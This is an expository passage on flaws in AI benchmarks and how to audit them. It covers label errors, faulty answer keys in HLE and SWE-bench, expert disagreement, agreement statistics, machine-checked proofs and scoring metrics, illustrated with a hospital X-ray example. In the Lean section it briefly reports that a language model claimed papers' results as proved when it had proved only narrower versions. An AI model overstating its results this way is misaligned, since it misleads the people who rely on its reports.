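*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm compared each label with a model's predictions and flagged labels that looked wrong. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they checked a random sample. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were errors, which put the average error rate across the ten sets at 3.3% or more. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. It was about 6% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

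The ImageNet figure was too low because the workers had looked only at flagged images. When experts checked 1,000 randomly chosen images that the algorithm had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels. Unflagged images made up 89% of the set, so these problems added about 14 percentage points to the estimate, bringing it to around 20%. More than half of the additional problems were mild, though, because the photograph fitted two labels equally well.

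Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 models on the ImageNet photographs whose labels the workers had corrected. A large model called NASNet ranked first against the original, wrong labels but 29th against the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. NASNet had not trained on these photographs, so it had probably learned the pattern of the labellers' mistakes from similar photographs in its training data.

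The reversal may be exaggerated, because the algorithm used predictions from a third model, ResNet-50, to pick out suspicious labels and suggest replacements. A photograph entered this comparison only if the workers agreed with the suggestion. This favored ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to 2nd, and probably also the closely related ResNet-18. On the full test set, correcting the labels left the rankings largely unchanged.

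### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The people who wrote the questions also supplied the reference answers. They competed for $500,000 in prizes and had to try each question on several leading AI models first. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one got it right. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for expert review. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

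A filter like this collects wrong reference answers. A model's answer can differ from the reference because the model is wrong or because the reference is, and the filter keeps the question either way. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers that no model ever matches. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. In general,

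share faulty after filtering = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − p))

where w is the share faulty beforehand and p is the models' success rate on sound questions. If p rises to 95%, the share of faulty questions reaches 51%. The better the models used as a filter, the more carefully somebody has to check what is left.

Before releasing Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), its developers had students from leading American universities work through a sample of 200 questions. They fixed or removed questions with problems like those the students found, then repeated the exercise on a new sample. They finally estimated that experts disagreed with the reference answer on 15.4% of questions. A later review of the biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement.

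The test's developers use that difference to explain a higher estimate from 2025, when FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. They argue that a single expert may not know of an old paper or a laboratory technique that justifies the answer. This is a fair point and explains much of the gap. But even the lowest of these figures is far too high for a test on which AI developers compete over a few percentage points.

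Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, produced a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and written solution, AI models attempted each question eight times as a cross-check, and in-house experts made the final decision. They kept 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts settled on final versions of 1,143. They labelled the remaining 689 uncertain.

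More than 668 of the 2,500 answers were right, because some of the revised questions had faults only in the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. The uncertain answers may well be correct too. One of the changed answers was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The reference answer was "less than 1", because computer chips introduce small rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, as the theory implies.

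Leading models scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version of HLE. They gained 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52% on those questions and from 33% to 43% overall. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, these figures imply that roughly a quarter of the questions were changed in this way. The order of the models hardly changed, so the original HLE was a better guide to their ranking than to their knowledge.

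Some of the gain may come from the method of correction, because the models' own attempts helped to identify faulty questions and a reworded question may be easier than the original. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but the results show no obvious favouritism. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8 points, about the same as its competitors.

### SWE-bench Verified

Program tests may also have such problems, even though a computer runs them and nobody has to give an opinion. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A system reads the description of a fault and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after software engineers screened 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each.

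OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to change a program that draws diagrams of code, and its tests failed any solution without a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

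The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are bound to be common. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. A system that failed only these would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Some systems did solve problems that were almost impossible from the description alone, and OpenAI found evidence that they had seen the solutions in training. This contamination was its other reason for abandoning the benchmark. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

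OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it also. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so there could be more broken tasks among the rest.

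By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that passed every sound task must have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. Faulty program tests can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and an auditor who examines only failed tasks will miss the tests that raise it.

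### Auditing a test

Label errors are easiest to find among the films that a strong product got "wrong", so the hospital could start by checking those. But if it checks only one product's misses, it will favour that product. Suppose products A and B are both truly 90% accurate, their mistakes are unrelated, and 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong at random. Both products score 86%. The hospital then re-examines only the 140 films on which A disagreed with the record, and corrects the 45 wrong labels it finds. It misses the other 5 because A's wrong answer matches the label on those films, so those answers still count as correct.

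| What the hospital does | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the original labels | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Checks A's misses and rescores only A | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| Checks A's misses and rescores both | 90.5% | 89.6% |
| Checks every film and rescores both | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Rescoring both products removes most of the false advantage but not all of it, because every correction went in A's favour. The hospital should therefore check the films that any of the strong products missed. This won't find mistakes that all of those products share with the record, and such mistakes are quite likely if the suppliers trained the products on similar reports. To find them, the hospital also has to check a random sample of films on which every product agreed with the record.

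The random sample also lets the hospital estimate the total number of errors. Suppose A is the only product, and the hospital finds 45 wrong labels among A's 140 misses and one more in a random sample of 200 of the other 860 films. One error in 200 suggests about 4 among the 860, or 49 in total. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single error, but without the sample the hospital would have no estimate for those 860 films.

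People who check answers should not know which one is the reference or which product each of the others came from. Otherwise they may defer to the reference answer, or to a supplier they trust. For *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models make decisions that fit a given character, three experts answered 176 of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the answer key. All three chose the reference answer on 157 questions, and two of the three did on the other 19. A fourth expert then reviewed those 19 and approved every one, but could see which answer was the reference. It would have been better to hide the key at that stage too, since those were the doubtful cases.

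The hospital also needs a rule for when to change a label. *Wrong but Useful* (2026), a study of messages passed between AI models, reversed a judgement only if two readers independently supported the change. It then repeated the analysis with one reader's objection being enough, to see whether the results depended on the rule. The hospital could do the same, and set aside films its radiologists can't settle, as Zhai and colleagues did with 689 uncertain questions.

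Each round of corrections should produce a new, numbered version of the test, with a list of the labels that changed and the reasons. HLE's developers plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so the hospital would have to rescore every product whenever it changed the labels. Rescoring takes minutes if the hospital has kept each product's answer to each film, which is a practical reason to keep the item-level records that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for. If a correction changes the question, as many of those in HLE-Verified did, the old answers can't be reused and every system has to answer the revised question.

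## When experts disagree or no one knows the answer

Suppose the hospital's three radiologists have read all 1,000 films and split two to one on some of them. A majority vote labels each of these films "pneumonia" or "clear" regardless of why the radiologists disagreed, but how the hospital should handle the film depends on the reason.

### Why experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree because some of them have made a factual mistake. For example, two radiologists may overlook a small patch behind the heart that a third sees, then agree once the third points it out. In a case like this, the hospital should adjudicate, either by having the radiologists look again together or by asking another expert to decide, because a majority vote would record the wrong answer.

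In other cases, the item is ambiguous. If a patient did not breathe in deeply, the blood vessels at the base of the lungs crowd together and can look like pneumonia, and a second look at the same film may not show which it is. The hospital can revise the item, for instance by adding a side view, or drop it. However, the product will be used on such films on the wards, so a test without them would be too easy. The hospital should therefore report how many films it dropped and how often the product flagged them.

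Some questions depend on values. Suppose the hospital also asks which films justify waking the doctor on call. Two radiologists may see the same patch and still answer differently, because one worries more about delay and the other about needless calls. Examining the film more closely won't resolve this. The hospital should report the spread of answers, such as "60% would call". If it needs a single rule, someone with the authority to set it should do so, and the hospital should record it as policy, not as ground truth.

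To tell these cases apart, the hospital can ask the radiologists for their reasons and have them reread the disputed films a few weeks later. A radiologist who overlooked a sign will usually accept it in discussion, as Duggan and colleagues found with broken ribs. If a radiologist gives different answers to the same film on different days, the film is probably ambiguous. If two radiologists describe the same patch but each stick to their answers, they are probably applying different standards.

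### Cohen's kappa

Before sorting out individual films, the hospital will want to know how much its radiologists disagree overall. The share of films on which they agree is a poor guide when most films are clear. Suppose two readers each call 10% of 1,000 films positive and agree on 90% of them:

| | Reader B: pneumonia | Reader B: clear |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: pneumonia | 50 | 50 |
| Reader A: clear | 50 | 850 |

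Agreement of 90% sounds high, yet B confirms only half of the pneumonias that A reports. If both readers had picked 10% of the films at random without looking, they would have agreed on "pneumonia" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of films and on "clear" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Chance alone therefore gives 82% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the readers cover:

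κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. It also depends on how common the finding is. If the two readers had each called half of the films positive, chance agreement would be only 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. The hospital should therefore be wary of comparing its kappa with one from a test that contains far more pneumonia.

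Cohen's kappa is for two fixed readers who both label every item. For three or more readers per item, *Measurement Without Validity* recommends a related statistic, Fleiss' kappa. Krippendorff's alpha, the most general of the three, can also handle missing readings and graded labels such as "mild" and "severe". The paper proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. For the two readers in the table, alpha would be about 0.44, below all three minimums. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance.

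### How disagreement favours the majority view

When experts disagree, a system can appear to beat them just by giving the most popular answer. Suppose experts split 70 to 30 on every item of a test, and the reference answer for each item comes from one expert chosen at random. A second random expert matches the first if both hold the majority view (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) or both hold the minority view (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), so two experts agree 58% of the time. A system that always gives the majority view matches the reference answer 70% of the time. It scores 12 percentage points higher than the second expert, even if it can only predict which answer is more common.

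If a share p of the experts holds the majority view, the lead is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

The lead disappears when the experts are unanimous or evenly split, and peaks at 12.5 points when they split 75 to 25. If the evaluator uses the majority answer as the reference, the system scores 100% and the average expert 70%, so the lead grows to 30 points.

This advantage can be real if the experts make separate mistakes about a fact. The majority will then usually be right more often than any one expert, and so will a product that reproduces the majority view. But if the experts disagree about values, the product has only learned which opinion is popular. The score would be the same in both cases. A fairer comparison lets the experts vote too. In the example, the majority vote of three randomly chosen experts would match the majority view on 78% of items, compared with 70% for one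 expert.

### Scoring medical AI against uncertain answers

Disagreement among experts can also hide a real gap between them and a weaker system. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 chest X-rays from Stanford that five radiologists had each checked for nine findings, with the majority view of the five as the reference. The study compared three other radiologists with four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, and reported the results separately by how closely the five had agreed.

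The ranking reversed for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The scores below are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of devices a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive answers that are right.

| Vote of the five reference radiologists | Other radiologists | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.98 | about 0.76 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.72 | about 0.76 |

The models moved ahead on the disputed films because the radiologists' score fell, and the models did no better there than on the clear films. Elangovan and colleagues explain the fall by treating each answer as the toss of a biased coin. If three of five experts back an answer, another expert with similar training has about a 60% chance of giving it too. The radiologists' accuracy, averaged over the findings, was 63% where the panel had split 3 to 2 and 95% where it was unanimous. On a test of 100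 items that all split experts 3 to 2, an expert would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting at least 80 right. If nine in ten experts agreed on every item, the chance would be 99%.

A single overall score combines films on which the reference radiologists agree with films on which they disagree, and it can make a weak model look like an expert. Earlier studies of the same collection had rated models as expert-level based on F1 scores of 0.60 for AI and 0.62 for radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues recommend relying most on the comparison for films on which the reference radiologists agree.

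Judging a product only on films with a unanimous vote favors radiologists, because those are the films they find easy. If a product were better than radiologists at detecting faint pneumonias, this test would not reveal it. The hospital should look at both the unanimous and the disputed films, and use CT scans, where it has them, to settle the disputed ones.

In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) kept all the films together and changed how AUC is calculated. AUC here is the chance that the product gives a random positive film a higher score than a random negative one. In their version, a film that three of five experts call positive counts as 60% positive and 40% negative.

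If three of five experts rate one film positive and two of five rate another positive, majority voting labels the first positive and the second negative. A product that gives the second film a higher score then gets no credit for the pair. In the new version, ranking the first film higher earns 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and ranking the second higher earns 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A mistake on a close call therefore loses much less credit than a mistake where the experts unanimously rate one film positive and the other negative, for which the credits are 1 and 0.

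The researchers rescored ten models from a public chest X-ray competition in this way. For an enlarged heart, the leading model fell from first place to sixth, and the model in fourth place rose to first. But the models were very close under both methods. The top four were originally within 0.004 of each other, and after rescoring, the new leader scored 0.836 and the old one 0.832. For two of the other four findings, fluid in the lungs and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia), the leader stayed first on both measures they used. Uncertain answers can therefore change which model ranks first when scores are close, but these results give no reason to think that a clearly better model would lose its lead.

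### Keeping disagreement or settling it

Lionetti and colleagues argue that test developers should publish every expert's label, because a majority vote makes a 6-to-4 split look the same as a unanimous decision. Someone with the separate labels can also check whether experts disagree more about some groups of patients than others, and test whether a system can recognise a disputed case. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems when labels vary, cites studies in which language models often failed to capture the pattern of human disagreement, especially on tasks that require emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

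Adjudication can also give false certainty. Elangovan and colleagues point out that if two doctors disagree and a third decides, the result is only one more opinion, and another adjudicator might have decided differently.

The case for adjudicating is strongest when someone has overlooked something. If one radiologist sees a small pneumonia and two miss it, recording the film as "33% positive" treats a mistake as a difference of opinion. The hospital also has to make a single choice for each film, either sending it to a radiologist at once or leaving it until morning.

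The hospital can use both. It can save each radiologist's first reading, hold the discussion afterwards, and record the outcome in a separate column. It can then score the product against the settled answer in cases where the discussion uncovered an oversight, and against the spread of first readings in the rest. The order matters because the radiologists can't give independent readings once they have heard one another's views.

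### When the system is right and the answer key is wrong

Even if all the experts agree, they may be wrong, and a strong system may be the first to give the right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, who also supplied the solutions. Without AI, a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem. The agents had to give their answers as numbers, so nobody had to decide whether two different-looking formulas were equivalent. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web, and Opus 5.5 got 46. The researchers ran each agent only once in each condition, so a gap of three problems could be partly luck.

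Chandra and colleagues initially thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case.

A later check found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, and the researchers accepted each convention the agents had used. That was reasonable, but expanding an answer key after seeing the answers could make it too generous, and the key may not cover the next system's choices. Rewriting the two problems and rerunning them would have been cleaner. Even the one problem that Astra failed was not clear-cut. It gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, and the intended solution relied on what Chandra and colleagues call "some play on the terms in the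 prompt". They kept the problem because physicists often have to work from imprecise data.

As systems improve, an answer marked wrong is more likely to reflect an error in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of 1,000 problems, and a system makes its own, unrelated mistakes. If the system answers 99% of the problems correctly, about 50 of its correct answers will be marked wrong, along with about 10 real mistakes.

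| | System wrong on 30% | System wrong on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the system is wrong | 285 | 19 |
| Only the key is wrong | 35 | 49 |
| Both are wrong, with different answers | 15 | 1 |
| Share of disagreements where only the key is wrong | 10% | 71% |

An evaluator who treats every disagreement as the system's mistake would usually be right about the weaker system but usually wrong about the stronger one.

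The physicists could accept Astra's answers because they could check them, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five, one of them Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all five mistakes were real. This is good evidence that the flags were trustworthy, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

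### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. A formal proof is one that a person, or more often a program, has checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales describes how AI systems now write such proofs in Lean, the formal proof system most popular among mathematicians. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which AI produced in 11 days. Lean checks that each step follows, so nobody has to read every line to confirm it.

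Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because Lean would reject any attempt to prove the statement. It is more dangerous if the formal statement is accidentally weaker than the intended one, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it and readers may think the stronger claim has been proved.

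Readers can also be misled when nobody has made a mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

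The same question came up with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof. In their November 25 report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

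Earlier that month, Douglas and colleagues compared the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which no proof checker tests for.

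A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. An AI system that turns a written argument into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a system can write a correct proof for people to read has to grade the written proof separately.

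AI can help with this comparison too. For *KAPPA* (2026; unrelated to Cohen's kappa), Xiao Wang built a set of AI agents that translate statistics papers into Lean and compare each formal statement with the paper before trying to prove it. The agents checked three published papers as they stood before their public corrections and found the known error in each. Without this procedure, the same language model reported some of the papers' results as proved when it had proved only narrower versions.

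### Consistency checks and later outcomes

No program can prove that a film shows pneumonia, but the hospital can look for contradictions in the product's answers. Brightening an image slightly doesn't change what is in the patient's lungs, so the product should give the same answer before and after. Suppose it changes its answer on 40 of the 1,000 films. Even without knowing which films show pneumonia, the hospital knows that one answer in each of those 40 pairs is wrong, so at least 40 of the 2,000 answers, or 2%, are wrong.

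This figure is only a minimum, because a product can give the same wrong answer every time. A product that never flags anything would pass the brightness check on every film. The hospital also has to choose changes that don't affect the correct answer. If it brightened a film so much that a faint patch disappeared, a different answer would not be an error.

Physicists have also used consistency checks on AI-generated results. An episode of the podcast SuperDataScience describes how GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a general formula for gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Physicists checked the formula against known rules of quantum field theory, and it passed. They still wanted a proof, because a wrong formula can pass every check they run.

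Sometimes it is best to wait for the outcome, as organisers of forecasting contests do. The hospital could follow patients for a month and re-examine the X-rays of those who come back with pneumonia. But a patient who returns after ten days may have caught the infection after the X-ray, and one who goes to another hospital may never appear in the records. The product's flag can also change the outcome. If a doctor sees the flag and prescribes antibiotics, and the patient recovers, the drugs may have cured pneumonia or the flag may have been a false alarm.

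To avoid this last problem, the hospital could run the product silently for a few months, storing its answers where the doctors can't see them. The doctors would treat patients as they do now, so the flags couldn't affect the outcomes. The hospital should decide in advance which outcomes will count as pneumonia and how long it will wait for them, because otherwise it could choose the rules that make the product look best.

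## Scoring the answers

With a reference answer for every film, the hospital can count the product's mistakes. It should count missed pneumonias and false alarms separately before combining them into a score, because a missed pneumonia does more harm than a false alarm.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose the product flags 90% of the films that show pneumonia (its *sensitivity*, also called *recall*) and leaves 90% of the clear films unflagged (its *specificity*). On the hospital's 1,000 films, that gives:

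| | Film shows pneumonia | Film is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Product flags it | 90 hits | 90 false alarms |
| Product does not flag it | 10 misses | 810 correct rejections |

The product is right on 900 films, so its accuracy is 90%. A program that always answered "no pneumonia" would also be 90% accurate, but it would miss all 100 patients with pneumonia. Half of the product's 180 flags are false alarms, because the test contains nine times as many clear films as films with pneumonia.

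*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 50%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends directly on prevalence, the share of films that show pneumonia:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the test, 10% of the films show pneumonia. If only 2% of ordinary emergency films show it, 1,000 such films will include 20 cases. The product will flag 18 of those cases and 98 clear films, so only 15.5% of its flags will be right, whereas a radiologist who had read the test report would expect half of them to be.

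The supplier can lower the cut-off to catch more pneumonias, but this also causes more false alarms. Suppose the lower cut-off gives a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 80%. The better setting depends on how many false alarms the hospital would accept to avoid one missed pneumonia. The last two columns count each false alarm as 1 and each miss as either 5 or 20.

| | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, miss = 5 | Total cost, miss = 20 |
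|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current cut-off | 10 | 90 | 140 | 290 |
| Lower cut-off | 4 | 180 | 200 | 260 |

Whether the lower cut-off is worthwhile also depends on prevalence. At 2%, it catches only about one more pneumonia per 1,000 films and adds 98 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss is at least 82 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital required the product to flag at least 95% of pneumonias, which only the lower cut-off does. That may well be the right choice when a miss means an untreated infection, but the hospital should decide knowingly whether a miss is that much worse than a false alarm.

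Other buyers face the same choice. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the example of a firm that is hiring, which should favour recall if it worries about overlooking strong candidates and precision if it wants to filter out unqualified ones.

### Metrics and the decisions they serve

| Metric | Definition | Decision it serves |
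|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of pneumonias that the product flags | Whether unflagged films can wait until morning |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | Whether radiologists have time for the flags |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | Chance that a random film with pneumonia gets a higher number than a random clear film | Which products to shortlist before anyone sets a cut-off |
| Calibration error | Average gap between the stated probability and how often pneumonia is present | Whether to take a "30%" at face value |
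| Brier score | Average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for clear | Which product gives the most useful probabilities overall |

Like precision, the F1 score depends on prevalence, because it combines precision and recall. This product's F1 score is 0.64 on the test and would be 0.26 at 2% prevalence, so F1 scores from tests with different shares of pneumonia are not comparable.

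The last three metrics apply to the probability underlying the flag, and their results can conflict. The table below compares three products run on the same 1,000 films. The first two flag the same 180 films and differ only in the probabilities they assign.

| Stated probability of pneumonia | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on flagged films, 10% on the rest | 0.90 | 0.144 | 0.090 |
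| 50% on flagged films, 1.2% on the rest | 0.90 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 10% on every film | 0.50 | 0 | 0.090 |

AUC depends only on how a product ranks the films, so it doesn't reflect the first product's severe overconfidence. Calibration error does, but it is zero for a product that gives the average rate for every film and so doesn't distinguish between them. The Brier score (lower is better) penalises both faults.

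Calibration matters when the hospital sets its cut-off by weighing misses against false alarms. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a film is worthwhile once 20p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability of pneumonia. That puts the cut-off at 1/21, or about 5%. With the overconfident product, the hospital would flag all 1,000 films, because the product's lowest probability is 10%. Probabilities that are accurate on the test films can also become wrong on the ward if pneumonia is rarer there. At 2% prevalence, only 15.5% of the films marked "50%" would show pneumonia, so the supplier would have to recalibrate the product on ordinary emergency films.

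### Partial credit, win rates and composite scores

The supplier also sells a version of the product that writes a short report on each film, and a report can be partly right. Suppose two systems report on the same ten films, each with five findings. System A reports all five findings on six films and none on the other four. System B reports all five on four films and four of the five on the other six. If only a complete report counts, A leads by 60% to 40%. If every finding earns a point, B leads by 88% to 60%. Partial credit suits a hospital whose radiologists will complete the report anyway. It can also hide a dangerous omission, because a report that lists four harmless findings and misses a collapsed lung scores 80%.

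A *win rate* is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a system wins, and it doesn't measure the size of each win. If system A's X-ray reports read slightly better than system B's on 60 films but miss a pneumonia on the other 40, A has a win rate of 60%. The win rate also depends on the opponents, since 70% against weak systems may be a worse result than 50% against strong ones.

The weights in a composite score can change which model comes out ahead. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 language models on health consultations in Japanese. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 0.694 for accuracy and 0.664 for communication, and GPT-6.1-Sol got 0.654 and 0.765. GPT-6.1-Sol leads by 0.710 to 0.679 if the two scores count equally, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads by 0.688 to 0.676 if accuracy counts four times as much as communication. Across all 18 models, the communication ranking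 agreed only weakly with the overall ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.33 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones).

Even a plain average involves a choice of weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, some with many more questions than others. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that averaging over questions and averaging over subjects give results several percentage points apart, and that researchers often don't report which they used.

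### Exact match and program tests

Written answers are also difficult to score because people can express the same idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the language models under test. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Evaluators can restrict the possible answers to avoid the problem, use a model to grade the answers, or pay people to grade them.

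*Exact match* accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference. It is inexpensive and perfectly repeatable, but it would reject "consolidation in the left lower lobe" if the reference were "left lower lobe pneumonia". Searching for a key word is more lenient but can accept wrong answers, because "no sign of pneumonia" contains the word "pneumonia". A system could also pass by listing every possible disease. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that faults in text matching inflated scores on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, by 5.2%. They also cite a study in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%.

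Program tests don't depend on wording, but they are only as thorough as the cases they include. KernelBench asks AI systems to write fast code for graphics chips, then checks it against a correct version on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the inputs were too narrow, which overstated the systems' success by 31 percentage points. For example, one function in such code turns every negative number into zero, so a program that always returns zero will pass if all the inputs are negative.

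Scoring can also go wrong on impossible tasks. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark counted an empty reply as a success on these tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested a program that never replied. It succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. An evaluator can find faults like this in an afternoon by submitting blank, constant and random answers before testing any real system.

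### Rubrics

When several answers could be good, evaluators often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. For HealthBench, the source of Hisada and colleagues' test, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. An answer earns points for desirable content and loses points for dangerous content. Its score is its total points divided by the most it could have earned.

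A rubric makes a judgement explicit, but the judgement can still be wrong. Hisada and colleagues translated 79 consultations and their rubrics directly into Japanese, then had physicians adapt them to Japanese medicine. In one consultation about chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly advised calling 119, the Japanese ambulance number. Its answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric, which required a Brazilian number, and 0.84 under the adapted one. Of 54 answers from the 18 models, none earned the nine points for the emergency call under the translated rubric, and 48 did under the adapted one. Over a third of the faults the physicians repaired were already in the original rubrics. One rubric took away eight points for sound first-aid advice, and another both rewarded and penalised stopping the same drug.

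None of this changed the ranking of the models much. Kendall's tau between the two versions' rankings was 0.82, and the average score rose by only 0.027, partly because gains and losses cancelled out within a case. A hospital could have used either version to choose among these models, but checking whether a model gives safe advice in Japan would have required the adapted one.

Physicians also apply the same rubric differently. Two physicians judging the same answer agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions each and reported that many of the largest disagreements concerned answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital. A rubric can prevent some of these disagreements by stating whether an implied recommendation counts.

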